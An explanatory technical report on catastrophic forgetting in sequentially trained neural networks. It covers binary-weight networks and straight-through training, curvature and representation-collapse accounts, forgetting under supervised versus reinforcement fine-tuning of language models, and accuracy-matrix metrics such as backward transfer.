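# Catastrophic forgetting in sequential multi-task learning and in binary-weight networks

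## Sequential training and binary weights: the background

Catastrophic forgetting is a large, rapid drop in a neural network's performance on earlier tasks, caused by training on later ones. It can occur even when the network could have learned all of the tasks together. Most research on the problem concerns full-precision networks, whose weights are floating-point numbers and therefore almost continuous. A smaller literature covers binary networks, whose weights can only be +1 or -1 when the network computes its output. Engineers develop them largely for small, low-power devices, which often have to process data as it arrives, with no room to store it for later training.

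### How a network learns a task

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result, called the unit's activation, goes to the next layer. The weights hold what the network has learned. Before training they are random, so the network's answers are no better than guesses.

Training needs a loss, which is a single number that is high when the network's outputs are far from the correct answers and low when they are close. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient, working from the output layer back towards the input. A gradient step then moves each weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

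w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is the weight, L is the loss, and η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the length of the step. Training repeats the step many times on small batches of examples. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

A task is a dataset or an objective that the network has to learn. A network can learn several tasks jointly or in sequence. In joint training, the network trains on the mixed data of all tasks, and the gradient steps lower the sum of the tasks' losses. In a task sequence, the network learns the tasks one after another without access to the earlier data, and each step lowers only the current task's loss. Joint training is the usual upper reference for what a sequentially trained network might achieve.

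Researchers often build a task sequence out of MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. In permuted MNIST, each task uses the same digits with the pixels shuffled in a new fixed order. Split MNIST divides the ten digits into five pairs, so the first task is to tell zeros from ones, the second to tell twos from threes, and so on. Zenke and Laborieux (2024), in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, use split MNIST to show how much the order of the data matters. After the first task, the network's accuracy on zeros and ones is close to 100%. After the second, it drops close to 50%, the level of guessing, and accuracy on later pairs falls similarly as training continues. The same network classifies all ten digits well when it trains on them jointly. It therefore has enough capacity for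 all five tasks, and the forgetting comes from the way sequential training changes the weights.

Forgetting can be just as plain when the two tasks come from different datasets. In *Synaptic Metaplasticity in Binarized Neural Networks*, Laborieux, Ernoult and colleagues (2020) trained a network on MNIST for 50 epochs and then on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, for another 50. By the end of the first phase, the network classified 97% of the MNIST test images correctly, while its accuracy on Fashion-MNIST had stayed around 10%, as expected from guessing among ten classes. In the second phase, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST rose to 85%, while accuracy on MNIST fell to about 20% within 25 epochs. The paper describes this network only as fully connected (every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next), so the results illustrate forgetting in general and are not evidence about binary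 weights in particular.

When new data arrive after a long and costly training run, forgetting on this scale means that the network cannot be updated by training on the new data alone. According to van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, even continued training on old and new data together often gives unsatisfactory results, and practitioners in industry tend to retrain the whole network from scratch periodically.

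### Early history

Researchers knew early on that new training would disturb old knowledge, but some expected the damage to be mild. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues suggested that the many small weight changes needed for a new task might mostly cancel each other out in their effect on previous tasks. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested sequential learning in 1989 and found otherwise.

McCloskey and Cohen's best-known experiment used simple arithmetic. French (1999) describes it in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review of the first decade of work. A standard backpropagation network first trained on the 17 "ones" facts (the sums from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9) until it answered all of them correctly. It then trained on the 17 "twos" facts. Within one to five learning trials on the twos, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later they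 had fallen to 1%, and by 15 trials the network answered none of the ones correctly. McCloskey and Cohen also tried different numbers of units, different learning rates and extra training on the first set, among other changes, but none of these reduced the interference to a satisfactory level.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, reached a similar result with a different kind of task. In a recognition memory test, people study a list of items one at a time and later say which items they have seen. Ratcliff trained and tested multilayer backpropagation networks in the same way. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. Their ability to tell studied items from unstudied ones also sometimes declined with further learning, or rose and fell irregularly.

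The word "catastrophic" came from a comparison with people. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (e.g. "dax" with "regal") and then learned a second set of adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first pairings gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen imitated this procedure with a network, its recall of the first pairings collapsed. They chose the term to distinguish this collapse from the ordinary interference that any memory shows.

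Some animals other than humans may also forget catastrophically. French discusses timing experiments in which rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They relearned the 40-second interval no faster than they had learned the 8-second one. Rats that had learned both intervals concurrently could switch between them quickly. French thought it reasonable to conclude that the rats trained sequentially had completely lost what they first learned, but left open how far catastrophic forgetting occurs in animals.

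"Catastrophic forgetting" can also mean overload in a Hopfield network, an older model that stores patterns of +1s and -1s in the connections between its units. The two meanings can be confused, especially in work on binary memories. A Hopfield network can store about 0.138 random patterns per unit, and beyond that limit it abruptly loses the ability to recall any pattern, old or new. Zenke and Laborieux point out that letting new patterns gradually overwrite old ones prevents this failure, whereas in McCloskey and Cohen's networks overwriting was the failure itself. In this report, the term always means the loss of earlier tasks through later training.

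### Stability and plasticity

Plasticity is a network's ability to learn something new, and stability is its ability to keep what it has already learned. Freezing all of a network's weights would prevent forgetting but also prevent learning, while letting them all change freely allows the network to learn a new task at the old one's expense. Researchers call this tension the stability-plasticity dilemma. French attributes its severity in neural networks to their use of one set of shared weights for everything they learn. This sharing also allows networks to generalize to examples they have never seen, so removing it would make them much less useful.

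Many proposed remedies for catastrophic forgetting rely on consolidation, which makes the weights that matter for earlier tasks harder to change. Some use metaplasticity, a rule that makes how easily a weight changes depend on its own history. Consolidation helps a network retain earlier tasks, but protecting too many weights leaves few for learning the next one.

Forgetting, which is poor performance on old tasks, differs from loss of plasticity, a decline in the network's ability to learn that makes learning new tasks poor or slow. A network can forget without losing plasticity. In the clothing example above, the network lost most of its skill with digits while learning the new images quite well. Loss of plasticity can also arise without any deliberate protection of old weights. Van de Ven and colleagues cite 2023 work by Dohare and colleagues, who found that training deep networks on a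 sequence of tasks can itself cause a substantial loss of plasticity. A method that scores well on old tasks may therefore still be a poor method for a network that has to keep learning.

### Why engineers build binary networks

The argument for binary weights is that they reduce the memory and energy needed to run a network. A full-precision weight commonly takes up 32 bits of memory, and a binary weight takes one. *Binarized Neural Networks* (Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues, 2016) accordingly states that a binary network needs 32 times less memory and 32 times fewer memory accesses than a 32-bit network. The reduction in memory accesses may matter more, since moving data often takes more energy than calculating with it. In the chip figures the paper quotes, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules, whereas fetching 64 bits from main memory takes 1,300 to 2,600.

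Binary weights also simplify the arithmetic. When only the weights are binary, multiplying by a weight amounts to adding or subtracting the input. Many binary networks, including those in *Binarized Neural Networks*, also restrict the activations to +1 and -1. A product is then +1 if the input and the weight have the same sign, and -1 if they differ. Hardware can store +1 as the bit 1 and -1 as the bit 0. It can then compare whole rows of bits with the logic operation XNOR, which returns 1 wherever two bits agree, and count the ones. If k out of n pairs agree, the weighted sum is 2k − n. For instance, inputs (+1, -1, -1, +1) and weights (+1, -1, +1, +1) agree in three of the four places, which gives 2 · 3 − 4 = 2, the same result as multiplying and adding.

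On a graphics processor, three such instructions handle 32 connections. This let Courbariaux and colleagues run an MNIST network seven times faster than with their own unoptimized code, with no loss of accuracy. On a large matrix multiplication, their code was about 3.4 times faster than a well-tuned commercial library. They estimated the energy savings from the energy used by individual operations.

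Networks with binary weights can still be accurate. In *BinaryConnect*, Courbariaux, Bengio and David (2015) trained image classifiers with binary weights and ordinary activations. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the version that used only the signs of its weights had an error rate of 9.90%, compared with 10.64% for the same network without binarization. They attributed the improvement to regularization, arguing that binarization added noise that made the network less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

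### Hidden weights and straight-through training

Training a binary-weight network is harder than running it. A gradient step typically changes a weight by a tiny amount, such as from +1 to +0.99, but a binary weight can only stay the same or flip between +1 and -1. Rounding to the nearest allowed value after every step would cancel nearly all of these small changes, and the training signal would be lost.

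The standard solution is to keep a second number for each binary weight during training. This hidden weight is usually a real number, though some schemes use an integer, and its sign is the binary weight. Small gradient steps add up in the hidden weight until their sum is large enough to change the sign. Straight-through training, the standard method for binary networks, repeats four steps:

1. Take the sign of every hidden weight. A value of zero or more gives the binary weight +1, and a negative value gives -1.
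2. Run the network forward on a batch of examples, using the binary weights, and calculate the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the binary weights.
4. Apply that gradient to the hidden weights: h ← h − η · ∂L/∂b, where h is the hidden weight and b = sign(h) is the binary weight.

The fourth step uses an approximation that gives the method its name. The exact gradient with respect to h includes the slope of the sign function, which is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps. That gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and training with it would leave the hidden weights unchanged. Straight-through training replaces the slope with 1, so the gradient passes "straight through" the sign function. A common variant sets the slope to 0 once the hidden weight's magnitude exceeds 1, and *Hyperbolic Binary Neural Network* (2025) still gives this variant as the basic method.

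Suppose a hidden weight is 0.03, the learning rate is 0.01 and the gradient at the binary weight is 2. The first update lowers the hidden weight to 0.01, so the binary weight stays at +1 and this change does not affect the network's output. A second update of the same size lowers the hidden weight to -0.01, and the binary weight flips to -1. In a full-precision network, both updates would have changed the output slightly.

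Hidden weights can drift far from zero, since pushing a positive one further up never changes its sign. Courbariaux and colleagues therefore clipped them to the range from -1 to 1 in *BinaryConnect*, a common though not universal practice. They saw the binary weight as a noisy, discretized version of the real one. Helwegen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2019) disputed this in *Latent Weights Do Not Exist*. They argued that if the binary weights merely approximated the hidden ones, replacing them with the hidden weights in a trained network should improve accuracy. When they tried this, keeping the activations binary, accuracy was consistently about the same or lower. In their view, the magnitude of a hidden weight works as inertia, so a larger magnitude means a stronger push is needed to flip the binary weight. This matters for forgetting because, during training, the hidden weight's magnitude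 keeps some record of the binary weight's past, even though the network's output depends only on the sign.

Developers normally save the binary weights after training and discard the hidden real-valued ones, which makes the finished network small, according to *A comprehensive review of Binary Neural Network* (2021). The randomized version of *BinaryConnect* was an exception and used the real-valued weights for testing. A device that has to keep learning after deployment presumably needs to keep the hidden weights or some substitute for them, and so gives up part of the memory saving.

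Explaining forgetting in binary networks requires knowing why any network forgets when its training data change, and how binary weights alter the effect. McCloskey and Cohen saw forgetting in a standard backpropagation network, whose weights were not binary, so binary weights cannot be its root cause. They might make it worse, because a weight that can only be +1 or -1 cannot take an intermediate value as a compromise between two tasks. But the inertia of the hidden weights might preserve some of the old solution. Testing these possibilities requires comparing binary and full-precision networks on the same task sequence. A fair comparison is difficult because, as Laborieux and colleagues note, binary networks need more weights to reach the same accuracy, so two networks of the same size are not equally capable at the start.

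## Why training on a new task overwrites the old one

When a network trains on tasks in sequence, each gradient step lowers only the current task's loss. The damage to an old task depends on how far the weights move and how steeply the old task's loss rises in the direction they move.

### The change in the old task's loss

Suppose training on task A has brought the weights to w, and training on task B then changes them by d, a list with one number per weight. For small d, the loss on task A changes by about

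L_A(w + d) − L_A(w) ≈ g·d + ½ dᵀHd

Here g is the gradient of A's loss at w, and g·d is the sum of each weight's gradient times that weight's change. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the weights change. The quantity dᵀHd is large if the loss curves steeply upwards along d, and zero if the loss has no curvature in that direction.

The term g·d matters most while task A is only partly learned. A single gradient step on task B is d = −η g_B, where g_B is the gradient of B's loss, so the term becomes −η (g·g_B). If g and g_B point in broadly the same direction, their dot product is positive and the step lowers A's loss too. If they point in opposing directions, the dot product is negative and the step raises A's loss, which is called gradient interference. If they are at right angles, the dot product is zero and the step barely changes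 A's loss.

Once the network has fitted task A, g is close to zero, so the change in A's loss depends mainly on the curvature term. The loss does not curve downwards in any direction at a minimum, so to second order, training on a new task can raise A's loss or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. Interference also returns as soon as the weights move, because A's gradient is then roughly Hd. Where the loss curves upwards, each further step of the same size in the same direction raises A's loss by more than the previous one.

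### Forgetting with capacity to spare

Forgetting can occur in a linear model with only two weights. The model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 0. Task A has one example, with input (1, 1) and target 2, so its squared error is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Both weights always have the same gradient, so training raises them equally until each reaches 1 and the error is 0.

Task B also has one example, with input (1, 0) and target 0, and its squared error is w₁². The second input is zero, so the gradient for w₂ is zero and training changes only w₁. It falls from 1 to 0, making the weights (0, 1). Task B now has no error, but the output on task A has dropped from 2 to 1, which raises its squared error from 0 to 1.

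The expansion gives the same number. At (1, 1) the gradient g is zero, every entry of H is 2, and the weight change d is (−1, 0), so ½ dᵀHd = 1. The agreement is exact because the squared error of a linear model has no terms above second order.

Yet the weights (0, 2) solve both tasks. To get there from (1, 1), the model would have to move by (−1, +1), a direction in which A's loss is completely flat. Training on B alone never takes that path, since B's example gives no reason to change w₂. Joint training does find the solution, because the sum of the two errors has its only minimum at (0, 2). Alternating between the tasks also works, more slowly. Returning to A moves the weights from (0, 1) to (0.5, 1.5), and a second round on B moves them to (0, 1.5), where A's error is 0.25. Every further round divides that error by four. Here, as in split MNIST, the forgetting does not come from a lack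 of capacity. (Binary weights could not represent (0, 2) at all, which is a separate difficulty.)

Hahn and Raghavan (2026), in *The Effect of Architecture During Continual Learning*, attribute forgetting more to limited capacity. They picture the acceptable weights for each task as a ball in the space of all weights. A network that remembers two tasks must have weights in the overlap of their balls, which shrinks as the tasks become less alike. They also cite an earlier theorem by Chakraborty and Raghavan that a network's ability to represent its tasks keeps deteriorating as tasks accumulate, assuming a small learning rate, a fixed number of updates per task and some change in the data with every task. Hahn and Raghavan conclude that the architecture must change as well as the weights, for instance by gaining units.

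They use the joint training objective, so their argument is about whether a good common solution exists. In the two-weight example, one does exist, but sequential training misses it. The two accounts are compatible, because a short task sequence can cause forgetting even in a network with spare capacity, and a long sequence of dissimilar tasks may also exhaust the capacity of a fixed-size network.

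### Similar and contradictory tasks

How much the model forgets depends on how the two tasks are related. Suppose B's input is (1, −1), at right angles to A's, and its target is 2. Training on B then moves the weights from (1, 1) to (2, 0), and the output on A stays at 2, so the model forgets nothing. Now suppose B has the same input as A but a target of 0. No weights can fit both tasks, so training on B returns the weights to (0, 0), and A's error rises to 4. The original task B, whose input partly overlaps with A's, causes an intermediate amount of forgetting. Training on an unrelated task can therefore leave performance on the old one unchanged, and forgetting can be worst when the tasks have similar inputs but require different outputs.

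Ibrahim (2026), in *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, measured forgetting in simulated electrical circuits. Training used gradient descent to adjust the conductances of the connections. Two input nodes had fixed voltages, and the voltage at a third node served as the prediction. Task A required an output of 1 for the inputs (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1). In a representative run, training on a second task with those targets reversed raised the loss on task A from 0.081 to 0.494.

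Ibrahim then tested 20 second tasks on each of ten networks, with random targets y₁ and y₂ for the same two inputs. The difference y₁ − y₂ is positive if the second task keeps task A's ordering of the outputs and negative if it reverses it. This difference had a correlation of −0.935 with forgetting, so tasks that reversed the ordering did the most harm. The overlap between the two tasks' gradients at the start of the second phase was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of −0.691. That fits the expansion, in which the starting gradient is a poor guide to the old loss once the old task is well fitted. Contradiction between tasks is easy to define with only two input patterns, but it can seldom be reduced to one such number in real datasets.

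### Width, sample size and early stopping

The size of the network and the conduct of training also affect forgetting, even when the tasks have nothing to do with each other. Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, derived what they describe as the first closed-form guarantees for forgetting in neural networks trained by gradient descent. Their assumptions are narrow:

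- The network has one hidden layer, whose units compute half the square of their weighted input. Only this layer's weights train.
- Each task is a two-class problem in which each class consists of two clusters of points on opposite sides of the origin. No straight line can separate the classes.
- The cluster centres of different tasks are at right angles to each other, and the noise around them is small.
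- The network is in the "lazy" regime, where it is so wide that its weights barely move from their random starting values and its output is almost linear in those weights.

Under these conditions, the rise in task k's training loss after K tasks is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of the order of

ηT√(K−k) / (D√n) + ηT√(K−k) / (D² polylog D) + (ηT)²K² / √m

D is the number of input dimensions, n the number of samples in each later task, m the width of the hidden layer, T the number of gradient steps per task and η the learning rate. "Polylog D" stands for a power of the logarithm of D.

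The n in the first term counts the samples of the later tasks, so, surprisingly, more data for a new task reduces forgetting of an old one. In this regime, training on a later task shifts the outputs on an old task in proportion to the overlap between the old inputs and an average over the new examples. Orthogonal cluster centres cancel most of that overlap, but an average over finitely many examples leaves a random remainder, which shrinks as 1/√n. The third term comes from the network's departure from linear behaviour and shrinks as the network gets wider. The middle term contains neither n nor the width m, so neither more data nor a wider network can remove it. All three terms grow with ηT, the amount of training per task, which is the argument for stopping early.

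The theorem requires a width of order D⁸K⁴ for forgetting to vanish as D grows. With ten input dimensions and two tasks, that is 1.6 billion hidden units, before constants and logarithmic factors. The bound is therefore a guide to trends more than to the size of a practical network. The trends appeared at much smaller widths in the experiments. On three cluster-type tasks, increasing the width from 100 to 1,000 hidden units reduced forgetting, but increasing it further to 10,000 made almost no difference. Taheri and colleagues also trained networks to distinguish zeros from ones in MNIST, using 50 samples, and then twos from threes. Averaged over 15 runs, the loss on the first pair generally rose less when the second task had more samples.

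Researchers have disagreed about whether wider networks forget less. According to Taheri and colleagues, Mirzadeh and colleagues found in 2022 that they always did, whereas Wenger and colleagues reported in 2023 that the benefit disappears if training continues to convergence. Graldi and colleagues proposed in 2024 a way to reconcile these findings, which is that width helps only in the lazy regime, with early stopping. The new theory is consistent with this proposal, but it covers only the lazy regime, so it cannot be used to test what happens outside it.

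Stopping training on B early limits forgetting of A but leaves B only partly learned. In the two-weight example, stopping halfway, at (0.5, 1), gives an error of 0.25 on each task. In another of Taheri and colleagues' experiments, with six tasks, doubling the number of steps per task lowered the network's loss on task 1 right after it learned the task but raised its loss on that task at the end of the sequence. Pulling the weights back towards their old values involves a similar tradeoff. In Ibrahim's circuits, a strong uniform pull cut forgetting from 0.257 to 0.036 but raised the final loss on the new task from 0.192 to 0.456. Taheri and colleagues proved that, in the lazy regime, a uniform pull is equivalent to using a smaller learning rate. Elastic weight consolidation pulls harder on the weights that matter more to old tasks, aiming to reduce forgetting while interfering less with learning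 the new task.

### Sharp and flat solutions

The curvature term equals ½‖d‖²κ, where ‖d‖ is the distance the weights move and κ is the curvature of the old loss in that direction. Two networks that do equally well on the old task can therefore forget different amounts after their weights move the same distance, if one started in a sharper minimum.

Language models offer a large-scale test of forgetting because they are trained on two tasks in sequence. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune it on narrower data, without most of the original text.

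Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, pretrained small language models with sharpness-aware minimization, a method that favours flat minima. At each step, the method moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. The researchers then fine-tuned models with 60 million parameters, pretrained on 192 billion tokens, on computer code. When the models had reached the same loss on the code, the pretraining loss had risen by about 0.5 after standard pretraining and by about 0.1 after sharpness-aware pretraining. The advantage remained when the two base models had equal pretraining losses, so the flatter model did not forget less merely because it had learned less to begin with.

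For a model with a billion parameters, the team used the method only in a late phase of pretraining. Forgetting fell by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems and by 35% after fine-tuning on an instruction-following dataset, but it did not improve with a music dataset. Rounding the finished weights to 4 bits also changes them, and the flatter model lost 40% less of its benchmark performance from this rounding. Flatness may therefore be relevant to low-precision networks, though a 4-bit weight can take 16 values and a binary weight only two.

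Sharpness may also explain why longer pretraining can leave a model worse after fine-tuning, an effect that *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports and calls catastrophic overtraining. Its theoretical analysis predicts the most harm when the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks are badly aligned. Watts and colleagues found that curvature along the direction of fine-tuning increased with the number of pretraining tokens, but more slowly with sharpness-aware training.

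They also compared the quadratic formula's predictions with the observed losses. The formula usually overestimated forgetting, and the gap widened with longer pretraining and higher fine-tuning learning rates. Curvature at the starting point therefore gave a rough upper limit on forgetting in these models but predicted the exact amount poorly.

Evidence about individual facts suggests a similar limit on formulas derived for small weight changes. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) studied language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They tracked the margin for each of 64 facts, which is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. For small weight changes, the margin shifts predicted by a first-order formula had correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 with the measured shifts. But five predictions of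 forgetting based on the formula failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any for which they had validated the formula. They could still give a reliable upper bound on the chance of losing a fact, but only where the fact's sensitivity to weight changes stayed fairly stable during the run.

### Collapsing representations

A different line of explanation looks at the activations inside the network. Zhu and Jin (2026), in *Why Do Neural Networks Forget*, argue that sequential training squeezes these activations into fewer and fewer independent directions until the old classes are no longer separable. They measured this with the effective rank, defined as

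exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where the pᵢ are the singular values of a matrix, which give its strength along independent directions, scaled to add up to 1. If r directions are equally strong and the rest are absent, the effective rank is r. If one direction dominates, it is close to 1.

The study covered four architectures. A fully connected network and a recurrent convolutional one learned split MNIST, with each of the five pairs of digits as a separate task. ResNet-18 (a deeper convolutional network) and a two-directional recurrent network learned CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, as 20 tasks of five classes each. Each network trained in three ways: with plain gradient descent, with a penalty for departing from the outputs of a frozen earlier copy, and with replay, which mixes stored examples from old tasks into the new data. The replay store held up to 2,000 examples.

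In the fully connected network under plain training, the effective rank of the activations fell from about 45 at the second task to about 12 at the fourth, while forgetting rose sharply. With replay, the rank kept growing and the network forgot almost nothing. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18's accuracy in the later tasks was about 20% with plain training, nearly 60% with the output penalty and nearly 80% with replay. Its activation rank collapsed under plain training but not under the other two methods.

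Zhu and Jin conclude that collapse drives forgetting, but their evidence is correlational. No experiment changed the rank while holding everything else constant, and replay could preserve both rank and accuracy for separate reasons. Some of their results also fit the theory badly. The recurrent network on split MNIST had a low activation rank under all three methods, yet it forgot almost nothing with replay. In ResNet-18, the output penalty greatly improved accuracy but produced the most severe collapse in the early layers' weights. Collapse also isn't necessary for forgetting, since the two-weight model forgets and has no hidden layer to collapse. The evidence seems to support a falling rank more as a sign of trouble in some deep networks, and perhaps a cause of their declining plasticity, than as a general explanation of forgetting.

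### How language models forget during fine-tuning

How much a language model forgets depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply answers, and training makes those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared the two on models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one target task and measured its gain on that task and its average drop on others, including mathematics and safety tests. The table gives their results for the two larger models, in percentage points. A negative drop means the model improved slightly on the other tasks.

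| Model | Target task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
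| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found the same pattern in a 3-billion-parameter language model that learned mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and in a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can. Both teams attribute the difference to where the training answers come from. Reinforcement learning uses answers that the current model already gives with some probability, so it adjusts existing behaviour, while supervised answers may be very different from anything the model would produce. Chen and colleagues tested this by having the model generate fresh answers at the start of every epoch and using only the correct ones for supervised fine-tuning. Forgetting became mild or disappeared, but not when the answers were generated just once, before training.

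The teams part ways over what to measure. Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, measured on the new task. For a given prompt, it is

KL = Σ p₀(y) log [p₀(y) / p(y)]

where p₀(y) and p(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after fine-tuning. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. In a small network that had learned digits and clothing images and then trained further on digits alone, a curve based on this quantity accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. In the language models, it accounted for 71%. When the team constructed supervised labels for the small network that solved the new task with the least possible divergence, supervised training forgot even less than reinforcement learning.

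Measures of weight change did much worse in the small network, accounting for 34% to 58% of the variation. The measure that accounted for 58% weighted each change by an estimate of its importance to the old task, which makes it closely related to ½ dᵀHd. This result is some evidence against a purely local account, though weaker evidence if the weights moved beyond the region where the expansion is accurate.

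Chen and colleagues found that the divergence rule did not always hold in their experiments. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation between divergence and forgetting on one dataset, but often a negative one on another. These correlations are weak evidence either way because there are only six data points for each combination of model and task.

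Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the rule should measure divergence on the old task's data rather than the new task's. They trained models that handle both images and text on a sequence of five recent tasks, including navigation and financial charts, and found that reinforcement learning also forgot catastrophically. Penalizing divergence on the new task failed to prevent this and slowed new learning. They proved that the drop in reward on an old task is at most a constant times the square root of the divergence on that task's data. The new task's data can substitute for the old only if the two are sufficiently alike. When the old-task divergence is expanded around the old weights, the constant and first-order terms vanish, leaving ½ dᵀFd, where the Fisher information matrix F replaces H. Their account therefore also depends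 on curvature, but measured from the model's behaviour on old inputs instead of its loss.

Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have a real advantage, but only under some conditions. *CFA* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting in four text-only models than in models that also process images, and almost none in one of the four. The favourable comparisons by Chen and colleagues also involved text-only models. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet explain the mechanism by which a larger divergence on a new task disrupts old knowledge, and that they do not know whether the relation holds for the largest models.

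Shenfeld and colleagues did rule out one explanation suggested by earlier work, that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes only a small share of the weights. They traced this sparsity to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format too coarse to register many of the tiny updates. When they repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the sparsity vanished and the models performed just as before.

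## How forgetting is measured

Most measures of forgetting are calculated from a matrix of test accuracies. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) proposed building this matrix by testing a network on every task each time it finishes training on one. The entry a(i,j) is the test accuracy on task j after training on task i, so the diagonal entry a(j,j) is the accuracy on task j right after the network trained on it. Entries below the diagonal show how later training affected that accuracy, and entries above it show accuracy on tasks the network has not yet trained on. Testing more often adds rows, which makes each column a learning curve for one task.

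### Summaries of the accuracy matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato reduced the matrix to three numbers. For a sequence of T tasks, the final average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

A = (1/T) Σⱼ a(T,j)

Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on the earlier tasks, from the end of each task's own training to the end of the sequence:

BWT = 1/(T−1) · Σ [a(T,j) − a(j,j)], summed over j = 1 to T−1

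A negative value means forgetting, while a positive one means that later training improved the old tasks. Forward transfer concerns tasks the network has not yet trained on. It compares the accuracy just before training on a task with b(j), the accuracy of the untrained network with its random starting weights:

FWT = 1/(T−1) · Σ [a(j−1,j) − b(j)], summed over j = 2 to T

A year later, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, defined a forgetting measure that starts from the best earlier accuracy on a task instead of the accuracy right after training on it:

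F = 1/(T−1) · Σ [maxᵢ a(i,j) − a(T,j)], with i running up to T−1 and j from 1 to T−1

The matrix below is invented. It shows accuracies in percent for three ten-class tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90 | 15 | 12 |
| After training on task 2 | 94 | 92 | 14 |
| After training on task 3 | 70 | 80 | 93 |

The final average accuracy is (70 + 80 + 93)/3 = 81%. Backward transfer is [(70 − 90) + (80 − 92)]/2 = −16 percentage points. The forgetting measure is [(94 − 70) + (92 − 80)]/2 = 18 points. It is larger in magnitude because training on task 2 raised accuracy on task 1 from 90% to 94%, and the network later lost that gain too. Chaudhry and colleagues preferred to use the maximum earlier accuracy because backward transfer ignores everything between the two endpoints. However, test scores are noisy and the highest of many is often high partly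 by chance, so the forgetting measure can be positive even when the network has forgotten nothing.

The mean of the diagonal, here 91.7%, is the learning accuracy, which measures how well the network learned each task when it was current. The definitions imply a simple relation:

final average accuracy = learning accuracy + (T−1)/T · BWT

In the example, 91.7 − (2/3) · 16 = 81. A low final average can therefore come from poor learning, forgetting or both, and telling them apart requires a second number.

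Papers sometimes define backward and forward transfer differently, so their scores are comparable only if the formulas match. *FreeMOCA* (2026) averages backward transfer over every pair of an earlier and a later task, which gives −9.3 points for the invented matrix. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022) defines backward transfer as the mean of the entries below the diagonal, with nothing subtracted, which gives +81.3. *Bayesian Structure Adaptation for Continual Learning* (2019) computes forward transfer without subtracting the accuracy of an untrained network, so its score on permuted MNIST is near 0.1, the accuracy of guessing among ten digits. Under the original definition, the same result would be close to zero.

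### Three test settings

The same network can also get very different scores on the same tasks, depending on what the tester asks of it. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, distinguished three settings, which split MNIST illustrates well:

- In task-incremental learning, the tester supplies the task's identity. For an image from the first pair, the network only has to choose between zero and one.
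- In domain-incremental learning, the tester does not supply the identity, but the network does not need it because all tasks share the same outputs. The network has to decide whether a digit is the first or second of its pair, which amounts to even or odd if the pairs are in numerical order.
- In class-incremental learning, the network has to choose among all ten digits, so it must also infer which task the image belongs to.

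Many papers distinguish "multi-head" evaluation, with a separate set of output units for each task, from "single-head" evaluation, with one shared set. Multi-head evaluation requires knowing which task each input belongs to. Single-head evaluation can be domain-incremental or class-incremental, so readers cannot tell from the term alone how hard the test is.

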